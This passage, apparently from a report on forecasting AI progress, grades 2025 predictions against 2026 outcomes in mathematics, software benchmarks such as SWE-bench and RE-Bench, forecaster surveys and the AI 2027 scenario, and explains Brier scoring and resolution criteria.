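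The claim about beginners was the hardest to judge. After learning the trial's results, Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected 7% of people with AI to finish in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat. Neither figure would be double the rate without AI if that rate stayed at 6.6%. But the forecasters did not have Rodriguez and colleagues' evidence that bad advice had caused many of the failures. That evidence is a good reason to expect more from current models, though it covers only one task, and most people who had the right plan for that task still failed. Repeating the trial with current models would be more useful here than another written benchmark, and the original trial cost $1.9 million, less than some benchmarks.

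The last row is based on the hints in LabBench. Agents that already have the necessary knowledge may need only better training in how to use it, and AI companies now have a score to improve. But the results come from a single date, so we can't tell from them how fast agents will improve.

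## A worked example: mathematics, 2025 to 2026

Most of the 2025 estimate for molecular biology is still unresolved, but fifteen months were enough to test nearly all of the estimate for mathematics. Epoch AI was right about the direction of progress but greatly underestimated its speed. The mathematics estimate is worth examining because it already contained some of the evidence for faster progress.

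### The estimate and its parts

Epoch AI's task list for mathematics runs from easy to hard. The evidence dates from September 2025.

| Task | Evidence at the time |
|---|---|
| Simple arithmetic | AI had solved the benchmarks, but even fairly recent models made mistakes |
| School-leaving exams | Solved, though sometimes unreliably |
| Hard school competitions | Largely solved where answers are numbers; sharp recent progress where students must write proofs |
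| Expert-level questions that take days and have numerical answers | Rapid progress on FrontierMath, but hard to interpret |
| Turning an ordinary written proof into a formal one that a computer can check | Few systematic tests, mostly on the statements of problems |
| Proving substantial lemmas or theorems | No systematic benchmark; specialised systems had helped mathematicians, who did much of the work |

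The last row is too broad. It covers both a lemma that a doctoral student might prove in a week and the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved since 1859. The benchmarks above it use questions with known answers, so nothing on the list measured how well AI did on the easier open problems, where the first successes were most likely.

Accounts of real use described modest benefits. Specialised AI tools had pointed mathematicians towards promising conjectures, but a reviewer of one such project wrote that it needed deep mathematical knowledge at practically every stage, from designing the system to proving the theorems. General-purpose models sometimes helped with a derivation but were far from reliable. Terence Tao similarly compared o1 to a mediocre graduate student, but he thought that one or two more rounds of improvement, along with links to tools such as proof checkers, might be enough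 to match a competent one, which would be of significant use in research.

Epoch AI also drew on 2024 interviews about what a system that could solve FrontierMath would be good for. Mathematicians expected it to check calculations, test conjectures and do routine technical work while people chose the direction. Richard Borcherds, a Fields medalist, ruled out AI overtaking humans at research within the next year, thought it almost certain within a hundred, and settled on "about ten years or so". Epoch AI cites this as a highly uncertain ten-year timeline to full automation. That is a stronger claim than his, because AI could be better than people at research while people still did some of it.

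Epoch AI concluded from this that AI would first become an assistant, much like the coding assistants of 2025, and would help formalise proof sketches by 2030. It thought FrontierMath might be solved as early as 2027. It was unsure when AI would prove substantial results on its own, but called it "plausible" that this would happen before 2030. "Plausible" could mean a 20% chance or a 70% chance.

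### What other experts expected

Many experts were more cautious. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, one question was when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem. The median answer was about 2054, according to Todd. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved one of them by 2025.

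The LEAP panel answered a similar question in August and September 2025, with almost the same evidence as Epoch AI. Its members estimated the chance that AI would solve one of these problems or substantially assist in solving it. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the median expert gave 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave at least 50% by 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less.

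Experts with high forecasts pointed out that mathematical work can be checked, and that AI systems had just reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. They also cited the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, within "a year or year and a half".

Those with low forecasts replied that olympiad problems can be solved in an afternoon with known techniques, while a mathematician can spend a career on a Millennium problem. They thought the Millennium problems needed new concepts and that current AI could only apply old ones. One expert wrote that AI's new results "would be very easy for top working mathematicians". Another quoted the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from being able to say anything serious about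 the Millennium problems.

Many also relied on the historical rate of one solution in 25 years. If solutions arrive at random at that rate, the chance of at least one within t years is

1 − e^(−t/25)

Counting from September 2025 to the end of each year, this rate gives about 9% by 2027, 19% by 2030 and 46% by 2040. The median forecasts for 2027 and 2030 are therefore close to the result of assuming that the problems would keep being solved at the old human pace, with AI helping each time. A rate based on one event is very uncertain, and the experts may have reached their numbers in other ways. But the forecasts allowed for little speedup from AI before 2030.

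Some forecasts were low for a different reason. The institute waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize, so several forecasters considered an award by 2027, or even by 2030, nearly impossible. That delay doesn't make AI any less likely to find a proof, so the medians probably understate what the panel thought AI could do.

### Five results from 2026

#### The unit distance conjecture

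Paul Erdős conjectured a limit on how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when n points are placed on a plane. A suitably scaled square grid gives about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant, and he believed no arrangement could do substantially better. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, the model's arrangements have at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that δ can be 0.014. Even for 10^100 points, n^0.014 is only about 25, so the improvement matters for theory but makes no practical difference to any arrangement a person could draw.

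Each point of the grid can be treated as a complex number a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers. Adding a number of absolute value 1 to a point moves it one unit, so a collection that contains many such numbers has many pairs of points at unit distance. The model replaced the grid's number system with a sequence of larger ones that contain far more numbers of absolute value 1.

OpenAI's staff chose a set of Erdős's problems and gave them to the model, which they had not trained specifically for mathematics. According to *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and seven colleagues, the model produced the disproof in one go. People then used another AI system to improve the write-up, and the nine mathematicians checked, simplified and generalised the proof.

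#### The Jacobian conjecture

The Jacobian conjecture is that if a polynomial map's Jacobian determinant, which measures how the map stretches space near each point, is the same non-zero number everywhere, then another polynomial map undoes it. In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, posted a counterexample that he had found with Claude Fable 5. It shows that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago had suggested the problem, and that several mathematicians verified the answer. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), Tao noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to check but highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

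#### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Millennium problem is whether, under these equations, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (September 2026) proves that it can. In the proof, a fluid at rest, pushed by a smooth force, forms a vortex that shrinks and speeds up without limit while its total energy stays finite.

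About 10,000 AI agents working together found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to formalise and verify it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. OpenAI's staff did no mathematics in the usual sense, but they steered the search. They assigned some groups of agents to prove the statement and others to disprove it, and moved agents from other Millennium problems once a smaller group had solved a related problem. They also used an AI system to pass useful ideas between groups, including to the group that succeeded.

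The agents also relied heavily on the work of two Spanish mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the two had developed a way to combine infinitely many well-behaved solutions into one that blows up. Their method needed a force that was not smooth, which the rules of the problem exclude, and AI helped to remove that obstacle.

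The independence of OpenAI's result is disputed. Hours before the announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University released results that he and Alpöge had obtained on closely related problems using several companies' models. Buckmaster appeared to suggest that OpenAI might have benefited from this work, according to Quanta Magazine. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before its release. However, it says it cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

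#### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis tightly limits how much the number of primes below a given number can differ from a standard approximation. On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean code. The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two programs had confirmed that it proves the right statement, and several independent checkers had accepted the proof.

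People contributed more here than to the unit distance result. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a description of months of repeated work with Claude under expert guidance. By contrast, most of the 377 results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt each. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) summarises Alpöge's account. He says he began in an easier setting, then steered the work towards a setting that might let him combine two ideas, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion near the end.

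Understanding the proof will take much longer than checking it. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements but does not yet fully prove any of them.

#### The invariant subspace problem

On 2 December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper signed by Claude. It answers a decades-old question about operators, which are linear rules for transforming the points of a space. The question is whether every well-behaved operator on the infinite-dimensional spaces that matter most here keeps some smaller part of the space within itself. The paper constructs one that does not. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), from the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, an internal model found the argument, Anthropic's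 researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer checks.

### The forecasts beside the outcomes

| Forecast | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI becomes an assistant first | Mathematicians worked with models throughout 2026, but a model disproved a famous conjecture on its own in May |
| AI helps to formalise proof sketches by 2030 | An AI system formalised the Navier–Stokes proof in 17 hours |
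| FrontierMath solved perhaps as early as 2027 | The best score was 94% by September 2026 |
| Substantial results without human help plausible before 2030 | Achieved in May 2026 |
| AI overtakes people at research in about ten years (Borcherds, 2024) | Undecided |
| A problem of Millennium rank solved in about 2054 (survey median) | Achieved in September 2026 |
| 10% chance of AI solving or helping to solve a Millennium problem by 2027 (panel median) | Two solved in 2026 |

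Epoch AI's predictions for mathematics were all correct, but they were minimums, and AI passed them early. The median forecast in the survey was off by 28 years.

Borcherds's guess is harder to judge, because research includes more than solving problems. W. T. Gowers, another Fields medallist and one of the nine mathematicians behind the *Remarks*, points out that mathematicians also build theories, formulate definitions and ask interesting questions. People picked most of the problems in the table. Gowers expects AI to do these other things at a high level soon, so ten years now seems more likely to be too long than too short.

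### Why the forecasts were too slow

In 2025, Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving a major open problem by December 2027. He has since said that he did not expect FrontierMath scores to rise so fast, and that he assumed a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new insights. The panelists who gave low forecasts made much the same assumption.

It was badly misleading. If the gap had been large, AI would have mastered FrontierMath well before it proved anything important. The best score was still about 40% at the end of 2025, and the unit distance result came less than five months later. OpenAI's internal model was probably ahead of the public models that set that score, so the order of events is uncertain, but they were clearly not several years apart.

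Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, gives a convincing explanation in the *Remarks*. To find the counterexample, a good mathematician would have had to spend a long time on the problem, try seriously to disprove a conjecture that Erdős believed, persist in generalising his construction, and know the relevant part of number theory. Few people would have done all four, but the model did, using mostly known theory. The forecasters who gave low estimates were therefore partly right that AI applies existing techniques, but wrong to think that this could produce only results that top mathematicians would find easy.

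Daniel Litt, writing in the same collection, suspects that other well-known problems have also remained unsolved because specialists held a wrong belief or didn't know a technique from another field. A benchmark of questions with known answers tests much of the skill needed for such problems. It is weaker evidence about problems that need new theory, and a forecaster in 2025 had no good way to tell the two kinds of open problem apart.

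Counterexamples may also be easier for AI than proofs. When Gowers first heard about the unit distance result, he thought the model had proved the conjecture and wondered whether it would soon be "all over for mathematicians". He was relieved to learn that the model had disproved it, because he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky. Four of the five results above are negative answers to the original question. The exception, the Riemann hypothesis, took months of expert guidance. This fits Gowers's view, but a single proof is weak evidence about how much help proofs need, and it came only six months after he heard about the disproof.

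Forecasters also gave too little weight to scale. A benchmark usually counts one attempt per question, but a company that wants to solve a famous problem can make thousands of attempts and keep the one that works. Suppose a system has a 0.01% chance of proving a theorem on each attempt. On any ordinary benchmark it would score zero. With 10,000 independent attempts, it would succeed at least once with a probability of

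1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 63%

The Navier–Stokes agents shared ideas, so their attempts were not independent and the formula is only an illustration. Making many attempts helps only where results can be checked easily and reliably. An OpenAI researcher estimated in Quanta Magazine that the computing for Navier–Stokes cost several million dollars. Few laboratories could spend that on one question, but it is a small sum for a leading AI company.

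#### The best warning

The benchmark trend was the best predictor of how fast AI would improve. Epoch AI's curve for FrontierMath was only slightly too slow, while the survey of AI researchers was wrong by decades. But the trend alone gave no information about new theorems. The most useful evidence on that was several panel members' argument that mathematics can be checked. Epoch AI similarly noted that developers can train AI on realistic mathematical tasks entirely by computer. It used this to predict rapid progress in general, but not when AI would prove theorems.

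Tao's testimony was also better than its most quoted sentence suggests. His judgement of o1 was soon out of date, but his expectation that a small number of further improvements would make AI useful in research held up well. The remark by DeepMind's head was close on timing. The Navier–Stokes problem was solved about twenty months after he spoke, though by a different company.

### What an assessor could have written in 2025

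The fairest test uses only what was available in September 2025. An assessor could have started by splitting the last row of the task list into open problems that few people had tried, problems specialists had tried for years, and the most famous problems. Bloom's website was a natural source for the easier groups, since it lists many problems that vary widely in difficulty.

The panel's forecasts then help more than they seem to. If the chance of AI helping to solve one of six remaining Millennium problems by 2030 was about 20%, the chance that it would settle at least one lesser problem had to be much higher. There were far more of these, they were easier, and only one had to fall. The assessor could have written something like this, using the IPCC's terms:

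| Claim | Probability | Confidence and main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2027, the best system scores at least 90% on FrontierMath | More likely than not (over 50%) | Medium; the hardest tier may take longer |
| By the end of 2027, AI can formalise a specialist's complete written proof with little help | About as likely as not (33–66%) | Low; few tests exist |
| By the end of 2027, AI settles an open problem that specialists had tried for years, with no mathematical hints | About as likely as not (33–66%) | Low; no benchmark exists |
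| By the end of 2030, AI does the same | Likely (66–100%) | Low; the problems may need new theory |
| By the end of 2027, AI solves a Millennium Prize Problem | Unlikely (0–33%), perhaps 15% | Low; the historical rate may not apply |

This estimate would have been more useful than "plausible before 2030", because a mathematics department could have planned for an even chance within about two years. The most dramatic events of 2026 would still have seemed unlikely under it.

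Anyone who writes such a table in December 2026 knows the answers, so hindsight may have skewed its probabilities. One check is to compare them with what well-informed people expected later, when they had more evidence than the assessor. On 16 April 2026, Bloom put the unit distance problem on a list of the ten best Erdős problems. He expected AI to make progress on at least a couple of them eventually, but not within a month or so. In August, Anthropic announced that Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but had found a new result related to it. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* said the hypothesis was no closer to being solved than a week earlier. Alpöge released the proof about three months later. It would not be credible to claim that a careful assessor would have foreseen this in 2025.

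The outcome alone also can't show that a low forecast was unreasonable. If one expert gave a Millennium problem a 20% chance of being solved by 2030 and another gave it 50%, the solution of Navier–Stokes favours the second forecast by a factor of 50/20, or 2.5. That is worth taking into account, but it doesn't settle which expert is the better forecaster. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis adds less than another factor of 2.5, because the same rapid improvement in AI led to both results.

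Chance affected the timing as well. OpenAI began its work on the Millennium problems on 1 September 2026 because its staff had heard a rumour that someone had already solved two of them. The rumour was about Alpöge and Buckmaster, who had actually solved a related but easier problem. OpenAI might have tried Navier–Stokes months later if its staff hadn't heard the rumour. The agents also might not have succeeded without Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's method.

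## Checking the estimates against what happened

A proof is either correct or not, so most of the mathematics forecasts were easy to grade. It is harder to agree on whether a claim such as "AI will fix software problems on its own" came true, especially once people know the outcome and want their old forecasts to look good. Forecasters can reduce this problem by deciding in advance how to grade their forecasts.

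### The steps

1. Save a dated copy of the estimate, and grade that copy even if it contains mistakes.
2. Split the estimate into claims that could turn out right or wrong separately.
3. Write resolution criteria, the rules for deciding whether each claim came true.
4. Name the leaderboard, survey or record that will decide, and a substitute in case it disappears.
5. Have people who did not write the estimate grade it, ideally two of them working separately.
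6. Compare the result with a simple baseline, such as "nothing changes" or "the old trend continues".
7. For each wrong claim, record whether a benchmark, evidence from real use or an expert misled the forecaster.

The saved copy matters most when forecasters later find an error in their own work. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a detailed scenario of AI development, with a graph of how fast the time horizons of coding systems would grow. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who work at the project, report that the graph contained an error. Real progress was 1.04 times as fast as a central trajectory from their model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the published curve. The first figure is useful for judging the model, but a grade for the scenario has to use the second, because readers saw the published curve.

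Resolution criteria have to cover practical details. Mantic's *What will be the best normalized score achieved*, a forecasting question about RE-Bench, names the website AI Digest as the source of the final score. A score exactly on the boundary between two answers counts as the higher one. Any AI system is eligible if it works under realistic conditions and has no unfair advantage over the people in the comparison. The question is about all seven RE-Bench tasks, but according to Epoch AI the final score covered only five, so good criteria also need a rule for incomplete results.

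### Scoring probabilities

The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, measures how far a stated probability was from the outcome:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The grader averages the scores over all the claims. A perfect forecaster gets 0, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

For example, AI Digest asked in its survey of forecasts for 2025 whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were. The table shows the median probabilities that Epoch AI reports.

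| Would OpenAI raise its rating for this risk? | Median probability | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, from low to medium | 60% | Yes | 0.160 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, from medium to high | 30% | Yes | 0.490 |
| Models acting on their own, from low to medium | 65% | Yes | 0.123 |
| Average | | | 0.258 |

The average is slightly worse than 0.25, the score from answering 50% every time. Nearly two thirds of the total error came from the question about weapons. A fourth question, about persuasion, had no answer because OpenAI removed the category. Three questions are far too few to judge anyone's skill.

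The squared error encourages honesty. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability q and states p, her expected score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second part doesn't depend on her answer, so she does best by stating exactly what she believes. Someone who is 70% sure can expect a score of 0.21 if she says 70% and 0.30 if she says 100%.

A range such as the IPCC's "likely" (66–100%) has no single Brier score. If the event happens, the squared error could be anything from 0 to 0.12. A forecaster who uses the IPCC's terms should therefore also write down a single percentage for each claim.

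The weapons question also shows that a clear outcome may not answer the question people care about. The survey question was about what OpenAI would announce, and OpenAI did raise its rating. But that doesn't show that AI helps beginners in a laboratory, and the trial by Hong and colleagues found no clear benefit from mid-2025 models.

#### Claims too vague to grade

Epoch AI wrote in *AI in 2030* that AI would "dramatically change software engineering". This is probably true already, but to check it, a grader would have to decide what "dramatically" means when they already know the outcome.

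The grader could ask several people who don't know the outcome to write criteria for the claim. If their criteria agree, the grader can use them and note that they were written after the claim. If they disagree, the grader should report the claim separately as ungradable, rather than count it as a success or drop it. If an estimate has ten claims, of which five were right, two were wrong and three were too vague to grade, its success rate is between 50% and 80%. Vague claims lower the bottom of that range, which gives an author a reason to write more precisely next time.

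### The software claims in *AI in 2030*

Epoch AI wrote that benchmarks of well-defined software problems, "such as SWE-bench, are on track to be solved in 2026". It expected RE-Bench to be solved in 2027 if the trend continued, treating a score of 1.5 as 100%. It did not say what score would count as solving SWE-bench, but 90% is a reasonable threshold because Epoch AI estimates that 5% to 10% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified are faulty.

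#### SWE-bench in 2026

By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had scored 95.5% and Claude Fable 5 95.0%, according to system-card figures collected by R&D World (2026). The claim was therefore correct, and would have been even with a threshold of 95%.

How difficult the forecast was depends on the baseline. The best score was 71.7% at the end of 2024, after the release of OpenAI's o3, and 74.9% in about August 2025. A straight line through those two scores would have reached only 81% by the end of 2026. A line that started from 55%, the record just before o3, would have passed 100% by the middle of 2026. Epoch AI's S-curve did better than the first line, but the second line would also have predicted that the benchmark would be solved in 2026.

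The larger problem is that it is unclear what the 95.5% measures. In February, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on this benchmark, which it had helped to create. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains the decision. OpenAI had at least six software engineers review each of 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). For example, some tests accepted only a function with a particular name that the problem description never mentioned.

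OpenAI judged these 82 problems extremely difficult or impossible even for an excellent programmer. They make up 16% of the benchmark, well above Epoch AI's estimate, so an honest programmer might score no higher than about 84%. A model that scores 95.5% fails only 22 or 23 of the 500 problems, so it must have passed at least 59 of the 82 faulty ones.

One explanation is that the models had seen the answers. OpenAI got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce original fixes or problem descriptions, in some cases word for word. It did not test Mythos 5 or Fable 5, and its engineers may have called some solvable problems impossible. Switching to SWE-bench Pro, the replacement OpenAI recommended, did not obviously favour OpenAI, even though a company might want to discredit a benchmark on which a competitor leads. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later scored 58.6% on SWE-bench Pro, against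 80.3% for Mythos 5.

Epoch AI now labels the benchmark *SWE-bench Verified* "Flawed". In February 2026, it improved the software it uses to run the test and raised the token limits, and scores rose significantly. Anyone who plotted the old and new results as one curve would mistake part of that increase for progress in the models.

#### Private code

Company code that has never been on the internet is a better test of whether agents can do a programmer's job. In September, Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) tested agents on ten tasks from private codebases, such as correcting bills and calculating taxes. The best agent, Claude Fable 5.1, scored 38.8%. The 640 scored attempts covered eight combinations of model and software, so each combination probably tried each task eight times, which would make 38.8% equal to 31 successes out of 80. One unusually hard task could lower every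 agent's score by up to ten points, so the exact figure is not very informative, but the gap between 95% and 39% is too large to ignore.

Agents have also done work much harder than SWE-bench's small bug fixes. METR (2026) found that agents at AI companies completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check, but were much weaker at problems that required strategic judgement. The benchmark score was thus a good guide to when agents would handle small, testable fixes, but not to how they would cope with a company's own rules and habits.

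#### RE-Bench in 2027

The RE-Bench forecast is still unresolved. Epoch AI reports that the best score rose from 0.61 at the end of 2024 to 1.13 a year later. At that rate, it would reach Epoch AI's threshold of 1.5 in September 2026 and the average theoretical maximum of 1.82 in about April 2027. The forecast looks reasonable and may even have underestimated the speed of progress.

The score of 1.13 is hard to interpret, however, because it covers only five of the seven tasks. The tasks' theoretical maximums range from 1.25 to 2.53. Depending on which two were missing, the best possible average on the other five was between 1.54 and 2.03, so AI had reached between 56% and 73% of that maximum.

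Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* uses METR's records to count passes and failures instead. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 97% of its attempts, compared with 62% for Opus 4.5. This suggests AI had nearly mastered the tasks by early 2026. But pass rates don't show how far solutions exceeded the pass mark, so they can't confirm or refute a claim about reaching 1.5.

| Claim | Criterion | Verdict in December 2026 |
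|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench solved in 2026 | A published score of at least 90% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year | Correct, though leaked answers probably raised the score |
| RE-Bench solved in 2027 | An average of at least 1.5 on all seven tasks by the end of 2027 | Open |
| By 2030, AI fixes problems and adds features on its own | Maintainers accept at least 80% of its changes to private code without rewriting them | Open |
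| AI dramatically changes software engineering | None | Too vague |

Except for the RE-Bench threshold of 1.5, the criteria in this table were set after many of the scores came out, so they are weaker than criteria set in 2025 would have been. There is still time to agree on a criterion for the claim about 2030 before anyone knows the answer.

### A survey of forecasts for 2025

The AI Digest survey had 421 participants, most of whom found it through AI Digest's newsletter or posts on X. About 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, though usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. The participants were not typical of AI experts, let alone the public. Epoch AI describes them as probably more optimistic about near-term progress than almost anyone else.

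Some participants also gave ranges that they were 80% sure would contain the outcome. The last column of the table shows how many of those ranges contained it.

| Question, for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | Ranges that contained the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
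| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

Across the five benchmarks, an average of 81% of the ranges contained the outcome, almost exactly what 80% ranges should achieve. Most of the median forecasts were also close, with Cybench the main exception. Some participants ignored the existing trend in Cybench scores, and many thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking skills. The second mistake was about the companies' incentives, so a better understanding of AI would not have corrected it.

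The FrontierMath forecast was excellent partly by luck. People who answered before o3's release were about 30% too low, and those who answered afterwards were about 10% too high. The overall median fell between them, almost exactly on the outcome. The starting and final scores also came from different testers. OpenAI had measured about 25% for o3, but Epoch AI, whose tests determined the outcome, measured at most 18.7% for the same model.

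#### The revenue error

Participants underestimated revenue by nearly half, partly because the $4.7 billion starting value used a figure for OpenAI from August 2024. The correct total for the end of the year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given $21.8 billion from the correct starting value. The old figure therefore accounts for about 40% of the $14.4 billion error. The rest came from underestimating growth, which was actually 4.8-fold.

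Forecasters could have found a better starting value with more careful research alone. To expect faster growth, they would have needed evidence that customers were about to spend much more, which benchmark scores don't provide. Epoch AI suggests collecting more data on AI's real-world effects, which would give future forecasters a trend to extend.

The measured error of a benchmark forecast can also change after grading. Epoch AI first reported OSWorld's outcome as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, which raised the forecast's error from 6 to 13 points. The benchmark's makers had also changed most of its tasks during the year, and about a tenth of the tasks use live web data, so the forecasters and the grader were not dealing with quite the same test.

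### How averaging changes a grade

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded AI 2027 by pace. If only half the progress predicted for a year happened, the pace would be 50%. In February 2026, they concluded that progress on the measurable predictions for 2025 had been roughly 65% of the predicted pace, and that most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule. In July, a preliminary analysis with more data raised the figure to about 75%.

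The result depends heavily on how the predictions are averaged. Averaging first within each category, such as benchmarks or revenue, gives an overall pace of between 58% and 66%. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

Suppose, for example, that one category contains six predictions, all at 90% of the expected pace, and two other categories contain one prediction each, at 40% and 50%. The three categories average 60%, while the eight predictions average 79% and have a median of 90%. Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer to average by category. This makes sense if the six predictions are really six measurements of the same thing, but it gives a single unreliable prediction as much weight as six good ones.

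The choice matters because people use the pace to predict what comes next. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating programming to superintelligence during 2027. The table stretches that timetable to fit each figure, counting from April 2025.

| Pace | Source of the figure | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | Lowest average by category | April 2028 | End of 2029 |
| 65% | Headline figure in February 2026 | December 2027 | Mid-2029 |
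| 75% | Mean of all predictions; also the July update | August 2027 | End of 2028 |
| 84% | Median of all predictions | May 2027 | Mid-2028 |

The same results from 2025 can therefore put the end of this process anywhere from mid-2028 to the end of 2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expect computing power and staff numbers to grow more slowly, and when they allowed for this in February, their estimate moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. They could have made the scenario look more accurate by reporting 84%, which would not have been false. They instead reported the less flattering figure and published the alternatives, which is about the best authors can do when assessing their own work.

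Some of the grades still depend on the forecasters' own judgement. They graded the speed-up of AI research as behind schedule, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how large it had been in early 2025. Someone with a different estimate for early 2025 would have given a different grade.

### Hit rates without probabilities

The annual State of AI Report ends with about ten predictions for the following year and grades the previous year's as hits, partial hits or misses. It never edits the original wording, and it gives a short justification for each grade. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, it counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses.

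That is a success rate of 48% if only full hits count, 57% if partial hits count as half, and 67% if they count in full. The range is wider for the ten predictions from 2025. Two were hits and five were partial hits, so the rate could be 20%, 45% or 70%. The writers themselves advise readers to be suspicious of the partial hits.

Even if everyone accepted the 48% hit rate, it would not show whether the predictions were good. As the writers point out, many of them concern unlikely events, such as the collapse of a particular company takeover. Being right 48% of the time would be excellent if each event had a 20% chance, but poor if each had a 70% chance. The predictions don't come with probabilities, so no one can calculate a Brier score. The writers could solve this with little effort by asking a few outside forecasters for probabilities on the day they publish.

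Up to 2024, with half credit for partial hits, the writers scored 75% on what AI companies would do and 63% on research, but only 38% each on investment and geopolitics. The last two scores are based on four predictions each, so changing one verdict could move either score by as much as 25 points. But the pattern fits the AI Digest survey, whose participants also predicted benchmark scores better than revenue.

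Many of the misses were right about the direction but too early. In 2018 the writers predicted that access to chip companies in Taiwan and South Korea would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. They marked this as a miss in 2019, which was correct for a one-year prediction, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls. The grader should still record that only the date was wrong, because a planner who had ignored the prediction after 2019 would have been unprepared in 2022.

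### Which forecasters came closest

Todd compared forecasts from several groups with 18 months of AI progress. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that when company leaders said something would happen within six months, it usually took six to 18 months.

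| Question | Others' forecast | Todd's forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Mostly below Todd's | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, end of 2026 | Well below Todd's on average | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon for 80% success, end of 2026 | 3 hours | 6 hours | Passed 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | 4% | Not given | 5.7% |
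| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $225 billion for leading AI companies | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd also grades his own forecasts, but he is frank about his errors. In both of his clear misses, he predicted much slower progress than occurred, and he thinks his revenue forecast may turn out too high. He and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

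His comparison is good evidence that most forecasts underestimated the pace of progress, but weaker evidence about which group has the best judgement. Progress was unusually fast throughout the period, so whoever expected the most progress was bound to look best. If progress had stalled, superforecasters might have come first and company leaders last. The leaders' statements are also harder to grade than formal forecasts, because most are informal remarks and graders can pick bold or safe ones to suit their opinion of the leaders.

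The AI Digest survey allows a slightly fairer comparison, because everyone answered the same questions. Participants who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 did about as well on the benchmark questions as those who expected it later, so accuracy over one year did not show which group was right about the longer term.

#### Few independent outcomes

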